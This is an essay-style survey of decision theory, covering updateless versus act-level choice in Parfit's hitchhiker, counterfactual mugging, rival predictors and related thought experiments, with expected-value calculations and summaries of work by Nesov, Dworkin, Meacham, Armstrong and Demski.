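| Offer | Limit | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 0.833 | 0.82 | $4.92 | $3.28 |
| $3 | 0.714 | 0.70 | $4.90 | $2.10 |
| $2 | 0.625 | 0.61 | $4.88 | $1.22 |
| $1 | 0.556 | 0.54 | $4.86 | $0.54 |

A proposer who knows the policy and wants as much money as possible offers $5. The responder then never has to choose at random, but he gets $5 only because he would sometimes have refused $4. If someone does offer him $4, he usually accepts, and he gets $3.28 on average, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused.

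The policy has the same weakness that Osborne and Rubinstein found in player 2's threat to reject an even split. When the draw comes up as a refusal, the responder has to give up $4 that he could still accept. A proposer who expects him to change his mind will offer less than $5. The policy therefore works only if the responder will follow it and the proposer can tell that he will.

### Forecasting and guessing

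A proposer can be right about most people even if her decision doesn't depend on what any one of them would do. Suppose nine in ten hitchhikers pay, and a driver picks up everyone because those odds are good enough for her. She is right 90% of the time, but she would just as readily pick up a traveller who intended to keep his money, so his policy doesn't affect whether he is rescued. If he cares only about his own interests, he does best not to pay.

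The 0.50025 threshold does not apply to her, because it assumes that the driver is equally good at recognising people who would pay and people who wouldn't. In general, paying is the better policy if

P(ride | pay) × (L − c) > P(ride | refuse) × L

Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much more likely the driver is to pick up people who would pay than people who wouldn't. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver picks up 90% of those who would pay and 89.9% of those who wouldn't, then paying is worth $899,100 on average and refusing is worth $899,000. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is just enough to justify the fare. If the two probabilities were equal, even a one-dollar fare would be wasted.

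A traveller might try to make himself easy to read, so that the driver's decision depends on whether he will pay. But a dishonest traveller would also want to seem easy to read. Parfit notes that a self-interested person may do best by seeming trustworthy and breaking his promises whenever he can do so in secret. If the driver goes by appearances that anyone can fake, her decision doesn't depend on whether the traveller will pay. Parfit therefore assumes that people cannot deceive one another, and adds that his conclusions may apply to real people to the extent that they are transparent.

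Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant connection subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, give the same answer to the same sum because both compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one in Paris would not have made the one in Tokyo green. A good forecast matches an agent's decision for the same kind of reason that the calculators' answers match. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to work out from observation which things depend on a decision in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

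An agent can lose a lot of money by misjudging what depends on its policy. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million on request. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and he predicts the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts it won't. The request explains this rule.

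An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But its policy affects only when the request arrives, not whether there is a scandal. An agent that pays gets the request in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that refuses gets the request only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

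### Other people have policies too

A proposer in the ultimatum game may likewise have settled on an offer without considering the reply. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, the post's author accepts that an agent in the path of a boulder should swerve if swerving doesn't affect whether this boulder, or any other, comes its way.

The mention of other boulders matters because a responder often cannot tell which kind of proposer he is facing. Suppose that some proposers know his policy and make whatever offer pays them best, while the rest always offer $4. If he accepts everything, he gets $1 from the informed proposers and $4 from the others. If he uses the random policy in the table, he gets $5 from the informed proposers and an average of $3.28 from the others. The random policy earns him more on average if more than about 15% of proposers are informed.

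In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that one can count on informed proposers. He considers a proposal that everyone demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy would avoid conflict if everyone adopted it and agreed on what was fair, or if the other party chose its own policy as the best response. He finds neither assumption plausible.

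Even people who accept the same decision theory may model a problem differently or notice different evidence, so one party may choose a fair policy when the other doesn't. The proposer also may not adapt to the responder's policy. He chose it without looking at hers so that she couldn't exploit him, and she can do the same. If she expects most people to give way, she may commit to keeping $6 before she learns anything about him. If he has committed to getting at least $5, there is no deal.

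DiGiovanni compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. He thinks being updateless does not help, because both parties then ignore the information that would have made one of them yield. He does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fair demands are safer because more people accept them. But he claims that nobody can be sure of avoiding conflict by choosing a fair policy.

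A commenter objected that the two parties need not think alike. One of them might read the other's source code, see that it will refuse a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that the same reasoning favors committing to a high demand, since the other party can also see that commitment and accept the demand.

A procedure for settling disagreements can affect what people demand. DiGiovanni discusses a suggestion by Yudkowsky that parties who disagree about fairness should make a series of concessions, each leaving both of them a little worse off than a fair deal, until they meet. Neither gains by asking for more, and both do better than in a fight. But a party that expects the other to back down may decline to take part, because it may fear that the other will start with a bigger demand once there is no danger of a damaging fight. To reassure it, the other would have to prove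 that it is asking for no more than it would have asked without the procedure, which is hard to verify because that demand was never made.

DiGiovanni also thinks that people overstate how often everyday life resembles the hitchhiker's case. He disputes the example of a job candidate whose demeanour shows the interviewer how boldly the candidate will act. Before the interview, the candidate should resolve to be bold, because the resolution will improve his demeanour through ordinary cause and effect. But if he has made no such resolution and notices that he seems shy, a sudden bold answer cannot change the impression he has already made.

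In the comments, DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of agent. Others treat the first kind well because of what they observe about it. The second kind does things that would have helped if it could have influenced others, though it never had that chance. He sees a clear advantage only in being the first kind. Retro-blackmail is a harder case for him, because the agent decides to rewrite itself only after the researcher has copied its code. In that case, the agent benefits only if the researcher's forecast follows the agent's reasoning.

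### When a withheld offer matters

Suppose an offer is worth v to an agent that makes the best of it once it arrives. A different policy would require the agent to give up k of that value, as the hitchhiker gives up his fare. If the agent's policy affects nothing except this offer, the costly policy is better when

[P(offer | costly policy) − P(offer | act-level choice)] × v > P(offer | costly policy) × k

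The left side is the agent's gain from the offer becoming more likely, and the right side is what it expects to pay for that. The inequality also applies to the blackmailer's demand, where v is −$100 million, k is the extra $50 million that refusing costs, and a policy of refusing makes the demand less likely.

A withheld offer therefore gives the agent a reason to change its policy only if a different answer would have made the offer sufficiently more likely. The dealer who missed her train would have missed it whatever the owner planned to say, so the left side is zero. It is also zero for a driver who picks up everyone, no matter how often she turns out to be right.

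The inequality uses both probabilities as they stand before the other party decides. A traveller who is already in the city knows that he got the ride. If he conditions on that, both probabilities become 1, and the two sides differ only by the fare.

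## Should you pay for a bargain that would have been good before the coin fell?

An agent should pay if it judges its policy by the odds before the toss, but not if it cares only about what it can still gain. Parfit's traveller at least pays for a ride he has had, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging has received nothing when asked to pay and will receive nothing afterwards.

### Omega's coin

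In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega tells an agent it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega never lies, and it can work out what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed.

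| Agent | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has come up tails, paying just loses $100. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses because paying cannot cause anything good. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also refuses, because it already knows the coin came up tails and paying would not be evidence of a reward.

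An expected utility maximiser facing Raiffa's urn keeps to its plan. In this case, it would plan to pay if it could plan ahead, but would then keep its money.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent cannot pay now to earn a reward later. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, but Nesov assumes that the coin falls the same way in nearly all of them. The agent therefore cannot justify paying on the grounds that a copy of it somewhere is collecting the $10,000.

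Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, whether the agent would pay or not. Then

EU(pay) = 0.5 × p × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000

and paying is the better policy when p is above 0.505. For a payment c and a reward R, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2R). If Omega asked for $5,000 instead of $100, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

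The agent also needs a reason to believe the story. One commenter on Nesov's post posed as Omega and asked every reader for $100, and another replied, "I don't believe you." Suppose the agent pays anyone who tells this story. For each genuine request, there is on average one toss that lands heads and earns the agent $10,000, enough to cover a hundred payments of $100. The policy therefore loses money if fewer than one request in a hundred is genuine.

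Other commenters replaced the $100 with something monstrous, such as fifteen murders. One reply was that somebody who hears such a request is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. That is a good reason not to commit the murders, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if it is sure of the facts.

### The same structure in a card game

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although nobody in it proposes a strange deal. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability b that the card is high. Alice loses b² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses b² dollars if it is low and (1 − b)² if it is high. If he believes that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

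(1 − q) × b² + q × (1 − b)²

which is smallest when b = q, so he does best to state what he really believes. He sits in the next room, where he can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. They play only once.

Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and a high card would cost her a dollar.

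| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Alice gives up 25¢ when she hides a low card, in order to save 75¢ if the card is high. But once she has seen the low card, she knows it isn't high. Anyone who wants to keep a secret faces a similar choice, because refusing to answer reveals nothing only if they also refuse when the answer is harmless.

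Never showing her card is the better policy for Alice only if Bob can predict her policy fairly well. Suppose he assigns probability q to the policy she actually has. If she never shows a card, Bob puts the chance of a high card at 1/(1 + q), so her average loss is 1/(1 + q)². If she shows only low cards, he puts the chance at 1/(2 − q) when she hides one, and her average loss is half of 1/(2 − q)². Hiding is better only if q is above about 0.76. If Bob assumes that everyone shows low cards, Alice loses a dollar by hiding a low card.

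### What the agent would have arranged beforehand

An agent that learned of Omega's deal before the toss could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. After tails, paying would cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so even act-level choice would favour paying. Both sides agree that the contract would be worth signing, but Nesov's agent learns of the deal only after the toss, when it is too late to sign.

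Defenders of paying reply that the agent can act as though it had signed a contract to pay, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the hitchhiker's case. Omega rewards any agent that would pay, with or without a contract, but after tails that agent is still $100 poorer.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing policies instead of acts is not enough to make an agent pay. The agent must also stop conditioning on what it has observed. Suppose it compares policies but counts only the worlds in which the coin landed tails. It then values paying at −$100 and refusing at zero, so it refuses. For this reason the paper prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

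One of Nesov's commenters appeals to regret instead. If Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated what you would do after tails, and you refused," the agent would wish it had been the sort that pays. The commenter argues that since this scenario is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, the agent should want to be that sort now, and such an agent pays when asked. Another commenter objects that the two scenarios are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. The argument from regret works only if the agent should still give heads half the weight, which the refuser denies.

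Someone who thinks about the problem before Omega tosses the coin has an ordinary reason to resolve to pay, if he can make a resolution and keep it. Omega will take the resolution into account, and he may get $10,000. Act-level choice supports making this resolution, so the two methods disagree only about cases where the coin landed before the agent first thought about the problem.

*coherent care*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes two jobs that a decision theory might do: advising an agent in a particular state of mind, and designing an agent. This distinction helps to explain the disagreement. The essay argues that the design view gives a better definition of a decision problem. Someone designing an agent before the toss would make it pay, since that adds $4,950 to its expected winnings. Someone advising an agent that has seen tails, and that wants only money for itself, would tell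 it to refuse. By the time Nesov's agent has to act, it is too late to redesign it for this toss.

An updateful agent has one way to justify paying. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent in such detail that the simulated agent cannot tell it is simulated. Omega asks the simulated agent for the $100 after heads and the real agent after tails. An agent that hears the request should then think it is equally likely to be either. If it wants the real agent to have the money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even after it has updated. This justification fails if Omega instead makes its forecast by studying the agent's character, because then only the real agent hears the request, and it can be sure that the coin landed tails.

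### A toss that rewards payers either way

People discussing Nesov's problem online have devised a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 either way. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
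| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays gets $9,900 whichever way the coin falls, and one that never pays gets nothing. The payer has more money in the actual world, whereas in Nesov's version it gains only on average, and only if one counts a result that did not occur. The case is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks an agent should always ignore what it would have done if it had observed something else.

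It is less clear that the case supports paying in Nesov's version. Before the toss, the symmetric game is equivalent to two of Nesov's bargains added together. Being willing to pay after tails costs the agent $100 if the coin lands tails and earns it $10,000 if the coin lands heads, whatever it would do after heads. Being willing to pay after heads has the same expected value, $4,950, so an agent that chooses its policy using the probabilities from before the toss has the same reason to pay in both games.

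An agent that cares only about its actual winnings has a reason to pay in the symmetric game that it lacks in Nesov's. Suppose the coin has landed heads. The agent's situation after tails would have been the same except for the face of the coin, and it would probably have reasoned in the same way. If it pays now, that is evidence that it would also have paid after tails, in which case Omega is about to give it $10,000. Paying is worthwhile if

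[P(would pay after tails | pays after heads) − P(would pay after tails | refuses after heads)] × $10,000 > $100

that is, if the two probabilities differ by more than one percentage point. An agent that follows evidential decision theory can therefore update on the result, pay in the symmetric game and still refuse in Nesov's. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses in both, since its payment does not cause Omega's prediction.

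A defender of paying might try to break this link by having Omega ask for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. But somebody who would pay $100 in the hope of $10,000 would probably pay $200 as well. With a bigger difference, the agent might no longer treat its answer to one request as evidence of its answer to the other. It would then refuse both requests and get nothing, although a policy of paying both might still have left it better off whichever way the coin fell. This is a good argument for evaluating policies as wholes when the best policy brings a gain after every result. But Nesov's agent would have to accept a sure loss for a reward that it knows it won't receive.

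Paying in the symmetric game and refusing in Nesov's both follow from a single rule, which is to pay if paying makes it sufficiently more likely that the agent actually gets the reward. Refusing in Nesov's game is therefore not the unprincipled exception that some people think it is. *Two Types of Updatelessness* similarly distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which the agent that decides also receives the gain, from "mixed-upside" cases like counterfactual mugging, in which the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In mixed-upside cases, the claim that paying has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. The post also notes that one can construct decision theories that secure the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, so doing well in the symmetric game doesn't commit an agent to paying in Nesov's.

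### A side bet on the coin

Another argument for paying doesn't require averaging over heads and tails. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. If it would refuse to pay Omega, it bets $X on heads. If it would pay, it bets $5,050 less than that on heads or, if X is less than 5,050, bets $(5,050 − X) on tails.

| Agent | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | X | −X |
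| Payer | $10,000 + (X − $5,050) = $4,950 + X | ($5,050 − X) − $100 = $4,950 − X |

By betting on the coin at even odds, the payer can finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser on either result. If the refuser makes no bet, for example, the payer can bet $5,050 on tails and have $4,950 for certain. An even-odds bet gains on one result what it loses on the other, so the refuser's winnings after heads and after tails always add up to zero, while the payer's add up to $9,900. However the two of them bet, the payer does better on at least one result.

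This answers someone who accepts the calculation before the toss but dislikes gambling. It does not help Nesov's agent, which would have to know about the deal in advance to choose its stake, and an agent that knew in advance could sign the contract instead. The bet also gives an act-level chooser no reason to pay after tails. By then it has won its $5,050, and paying would only reduce that by $100. Omega foresees the refusal, so if the coin lands heads, the agent loses its $5,050 and gets no reward.

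### An agreement that nobody made

The refuser can accept all the figures so far and agree that his unwillingness to pay would have cost him $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But it landed tails, and Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality depends on whether the agent pays. The refuser also hasn't promised Omega anything.

A defender of paying might say that he would have agreed to the deal if Omega had proposed it before the toss. Dworkin considers an argument of this kind about a poker game. In the middle of a hand, two players find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other knows he is going to win and wants the money in the pot. The player with the winning hand would certainly have agreed to throw in such hands if someone had proposed that rule before the game.

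Dworkin denies that the opponent is bound by an agreement he would have made but didn't. An actual contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if one of them misjudged his own interests, but a hypothetical contract, Dworkin writes, is "no contract at all". When the first player says that his opponent would have agreed, he is pointing out that the suggestion is so fair and sensible that only someone with an immediate interest against it could object. If the opponent can show that the suggestion is unfair, he has nothing left to answer.

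Dworkin adds that it matters why someone would have agreed. The second player may have been so keen to play that he would have accepted any rule his opponent insisted on. If so, he can admit it and count himself lucky that the subject never came up.

Before the toss, Nesov's agent would have agreed to the deal because it was worth $4,950 on average, but that reason disappeared when the coin landed. Fairness doesn't obviously give the agent another reason to pay. Omega risked having to pay $10,000 only with agents that would pay the $100. If this agent refuses, Omega would have given it nothing after heads either, so Omega has no grounds for complaint.

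One of Nesov's commenters offers a case with better grounds for paying. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour and best friend buys one for you, and it loses. He asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and several commenters thought you should repay him. One of them asked whether people gave the same answer to Omega.

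Others pointed out that the friend's case differs from Omega's. You have a friendship to look after, and you may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket. Dworkin's example of the unconscious patient suggests another difference: like the doctor, the friend acted for someone who could not be consulted, on a good guess about what that person would want at that moment, and he spent his own money doing it. Those are reasons to repay him even though you never agreed to buy a ticket, and Omega can't appeal to any of them.

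A defender of paying can concede all this, because the policy argument rests on payoffs and does not need a promise. Omega pays after heads only if the agent would actually hand over the money after tails. An agent that would have agreed to the deal before the toss, but would refuse after tails, therefore gets nothing after heads. In Dworkin's game, nothing depends on whether the player would throw in a winning hand. But we could change the game so that the host invites only people she expects to throw in a winning hand if the deck turns out to be short. Being willing to do so would then get a player invited, though he would still have promised nothing.

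That player at least got his seat, whereas in Nesov's problem the reward that makes paying the better policy comes only if the coin lands heads. The reply explains why, given the odds before the toss, it was better to be an agent that would pay, but not why an agent that knows the coin landed tails should still go by those odds. Dworkin's distinction between antecedent and actual interest doesn't answer this either, since he used it to argue about what others may fairly impose on a person, not about which interest the person should pursue.

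Someone who can't decide might pay as a hedge. Suppose he assigns probability u to policy-level choice being correct, and he values paying at $4,950 if it is and at −$100 if it isn't. He should then pay if u is above about 2%. But this calculation treats the $4,950 as comparable to $100 in his pocket, and an act-level chooser would say that nobody can now receive it. Someone who hedges this way is also easy to exploit. If Omega's reward were $1,000,000, he would pay even if u were only 0.02%.

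### Agents that cannot bind themselves

Philosophers have argued about similar cases without mentioning Omega. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended act-level choice against examples in which it leads to disaster. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham sets out their defence and rejects it.

In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting one more piece never changes whether she accepts infinitely many, so each time Eve does better to accept, provided she treats her other choices as independent of this one. She accepts every piece and ends up with 1 −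 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, not on her reasoning. If she could bind herself irrevocably to a course of action, she would accept some finite number of pieces and stop. They think rational agents who lack this ability can be exploited in some situations. The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

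An agent that refuses Omega can give the same defence. It would have signed Nesov's contract if it had heard about the deal in time. It missed a good bargain through bad luck, and it makes no mistake by keeping its $100.

Meacham objects that an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He compares the principle to a defence of causal decision theory in a case where Death predicts which of two cities a man will go to and waits for him there. If the man can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, he has an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't tell him what to do if he has no coin. Meacham accepts that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories avoid Eve's result without it.

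He constructs one himself, which he calls cohesive decision theory. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have bound itself to do. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and its options. The value of a strategy is

CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

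where the sum is over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially assigned to w, and ic(w : strategy) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows the strategy. This is a form of policy-level choice, and an agent that uses it pays Omega if its initial credences give heads and tails equal weight.

Such an agent still uses what it learns. Its strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences, so it hands over $100 when it knows that Omega's coin landed tails and not otherwise. It does not need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan, which distinguishes Meacham's theory from McClennen's resolute choice. Nesov's agent never had the chance to make a plan, so resolute choice by itself gives it no reason to pay.

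Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable on its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current credences, they are assuming the theory they are trying to defend. If they want reasons to believe cohesive decision theory, he answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

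By that test, Nesov's problem gives the theory much less support than Eve's does. Eve ends up worse off than if she had refused every piece, and we can see this without considering a world that didn't come about. An agent that refuses Omega after tails ends up $100 better off than one that pays. Even Nesov, who posed the problem as a challenge, grants that paying seems absurd from the agent's current position.

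Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results of its own. In his example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she expects to drink once she is there. He also allows that standard decision theory may be the most plausible theory overall.

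Meacham's theory needs an account of which credences are the initial ones. He thinks using whatever credences the agent happened to have first would be arbitrary, and prefers the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. Which credences are used can determine whether the agent pays. If the agent already knew when it formed its first credences that the coin would land tails, a strategy of paying would be worth −$100 according to those credences.

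## From how early a point of view should unoffered deals be judged?

If an agent honours unoffered deals because it does better that way, it should judge them from the first moment it could have committed to a policy, and no earlier. From an earlier point of view, it would also have to honour deals that could never have benefited it. But agents that judge from the same moment can still disagree about whether to pay Omega if their priors differ.

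The starting point determines which observations the agent leaves out of its calculation. This is why paying Omega is worth $4,950 before the agent knows the result and −$100 afterwards. The prior determines what else might have happened from that starting point and how likely each possibility was. These possibilities can include other predictors, who reward different answers, and other agents who might have existed instead.

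### Insurance against not existing

Armstrong argued against the idea of a universal trade agreement among all possible agents, comparing bargains that predate the agent to insurance that arrives too late. Under such an agreement, each agent would give some weight to the values of agents that might have existed in its place, because they would all have accepted this before any of them knew which would exist. The arguments for the agreement resemble those for UDT, but Armstrong thinks it lacks UDT's main support, which is that the agent profits.

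An agent that expects to meet predictors can benefit from rewriting itself into one that does well with them. As in the retro-blackmail problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory will rewrite itself only to do well on future predictions, but one that recognises its correlation with earlier predictions will rewrite itself to do well on those too. Neither agent gains by rewriting itself if it already knows that Omega's coin has landed tails.

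The relevant time is when the agent learns the result. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Sunday, on Monday the agent adopts a general policy of paying, and on Tuesday the agent hears the result. On Monday it still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so if it recognises the correlation, it expects the policy to earn $4,950 from this coin. If it had heard on Sunday that the coin landed tails, it would have had no reason on Monday to include this coin in its policy.

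Armstrong also replaces the coin with arithmetic. Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323, and would have paid a reward if the product had been different. While the agent is briefly unsure of the product, it could commit itself to paying. Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the multiplication instead and keep its money. He thinks an agent that first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails should also keep its money, because it has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

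The arithmetic example is less clear-cut than Armstrong suggests. If the agent gives even odds to the product being 323, it expects to gain $4,950 by committing and nothing by checking first, because Omega rewards only agents that would pay. If Omega picked equations at random from a list on which half are false, asked for $100 when the equation was true, and rewarded agents that would have paid when it was false, agents that committed before checking would do very well on average. The commitment looks foolish in Armstrong's case because few people would give even odds on a product they can work out in seconds.

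An agent cannot agree to a deal before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling an agent that there was an even chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in its place. Both possible agents might have gained, by their own standards, from a deal in which whichever one was born partly served the other's values. But by the time the agent can agree to anything, it already has its own values, and by those values it only loses from the deal.

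He allows three exceptions:

- If somebody simulated both agents before either existed, the simulated agents could profit by making a deal. An agent that isn't sure whether it is the simulation may therefore have a reason to agree.
- If many other agents had committed themselves to the agreement and to enforcing it, an existing agent could profit by complying.
- If the worlds in which the agent never existed are real, and it cares about what happens there, it has something to gain from trading with their inhabitants. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, a bargain between parties that cannot affect each other causally.

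A defender of the universal agreement can object that Armstrong judges every point of view by whether the agent would gain by adopting it now. This test judges a policy by the gain from a single act, and someone who thinks the earlier point of view is right in itself won't accept it. But that defender has to explain what makes the earlier point of view right, because an agent that ignores the universal agreement will never find that it would gain by changing its mind.

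### Rival predictors

Even an agent that judges from before the toss may have to consider predictors other than Omega. People discussing counterfactual mugging online have imagined a rival that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega after tails, and nothing to anyone who would pay. The agent never meets both. Suppose its prior gives probability n to meeting the rival and 1 − n to meeting Omega. Then

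EU(pay) = (1 − n) × $4,950

EU(refuse) = n × $10,000

Paying is better when 4,950 − 4,950n > 10,000n, so n must be below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. If the two predictors are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000.

An agent that has met Omega knows that it hasn't met the rival. Whether this helps depends on what the agent conditions on.

| What the agent conditions on | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What it does |
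|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 − n) × $4,950 | n × $10,000 | pays if n is below 0.331 |
| Meeting Omega | $4,950 | $0 | pays |
| Meeting Omega, and the coin landing tails | −$100 | $0 | refuses |

The usual argument for paying in counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent takes into account that it has met Omega but ignores how the coin landed. A commenter who defended this practice admitted that UDT gives no reason to treat the two observations differently, since it tries to ignore both. His only reason for excluding rivals to Omega was that nobody could calculate anything otherwise. If people can add a rival to this problem, they can add others to any thought experiment and make any answer come out best.

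The same commenter suggested that rivals might not matter even if we include them, because they would cancel out. For every predictor that rewards refusing, we can imagine an opposite one that rewards paying. If the opposite predictor also pays $10,000 and has probability m, paying is better than refusing by

(1 − n − m) × $4,950 + (m − n) × $10,000

When m equals n, the last term disappears and the agent pays. But the two probabilities need not be equal, and a small difference between them matters more as the rewards get larger.

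Another reply is that meeting Omega should influence which prior we consider reasonable. The agent has seen Omega but never the rival, so it has much better reason to think that Omega would have kept its side of the deal. The obvious objection is that an agent that chooses its prior this way has updated after all.

One version of the reply avoids this objection by appealing to simplicity. The Solomonoff prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. The rival responds to what the agent would do if it met Omega, so any description of the rival must include a description of Omega and something more. The rival is therefore less likely than Omega, whether or not the agent has met Omega. If the rival's description were only one digit longer, n would be 1/3, and refusing would still be very slightly better. If it were two digits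 longer, n would be 1/5, and the agent would pay.

A bigger prize can reverse this result. If the rival offered $10 billion, the agent should refuse unless n were below about one in two million. Adding a few zeros to the prize makes its description only a little longer, so the simplicity argument also needs some limit on how much the agent can value a prize.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, replaces the rival with a world of lizards. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If their reward is large enough, an agent that follows UDT will refuse Omega on Earth, even though it can see that there are no lizards there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds like this one, and UDT never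 discards them.

A commenter on Demski's post asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An updateful agent might believe that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that priors can mislead both kinds of agent, but he thinks the problem is worse for UDT. An updateful agent can dismiss the lizards once it knows that it is on Earth, though nothing it sees before death rules out the god.

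Another commenter pointed out that worlds that punish updateful behaviour might cancel out Lizard World. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but he doubts that everything cancels. He still expects that in many situations such an agent would respond more to imaginary worlds than to the one it is in.

### The same coin every week

In Demski's main example, an agent pays Omega $100 after a coin lands tails. A week later Omega comes back, says it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week it predicted the agent would have paid after tails.

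Judged from before the toss, each of these requests is as good a deal as the first, so an agent that follows UDT pays every week. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 because of one coin toss whose result it has known for nearly two years. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then.

Some of Demski's readers were not persuaded by the example. One said the case was no different from a single request for a recurring payment, and another noted that the agent learns nothing relevant from one week to the next. Demski came to agree that the example persuades mainly those who already share his intuition. Repetition gives the agent no new reason to refuse, but it makes what the agent loses by ignoring the coin harder to overlook.

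He uses the example to introduce a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₜ be that prior conditioned on everything the agent has observed up to time t. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P at time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) = t, the agent is fully updateful. If f(t) lags behind t, the agent ignores recent observations but eventually uses every observation.

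Suppose the lag is 52 weeks and the agent first hears about the coin in week 1. It pays for 52 weeks and then stops. After tails it loses $5,200, and after heads it would have gained $520,000. If Omega instead tossed a new coin every week, the agent would never stop paying, because each result would be new to it when Omega asked. The rule lets an agent accept counterfactual mugging without paying forever for one toss.

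The rule's weakness is that it gives the agent a reason to remove it. Before the toss, an agent that knows it will stop paying after a year can see that it would do better never to stop, so it would rewrite itself if it could. Demski presents Eventual Learning as one way to keep something odd in an agent's prior from making it repeat a mistake forever, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

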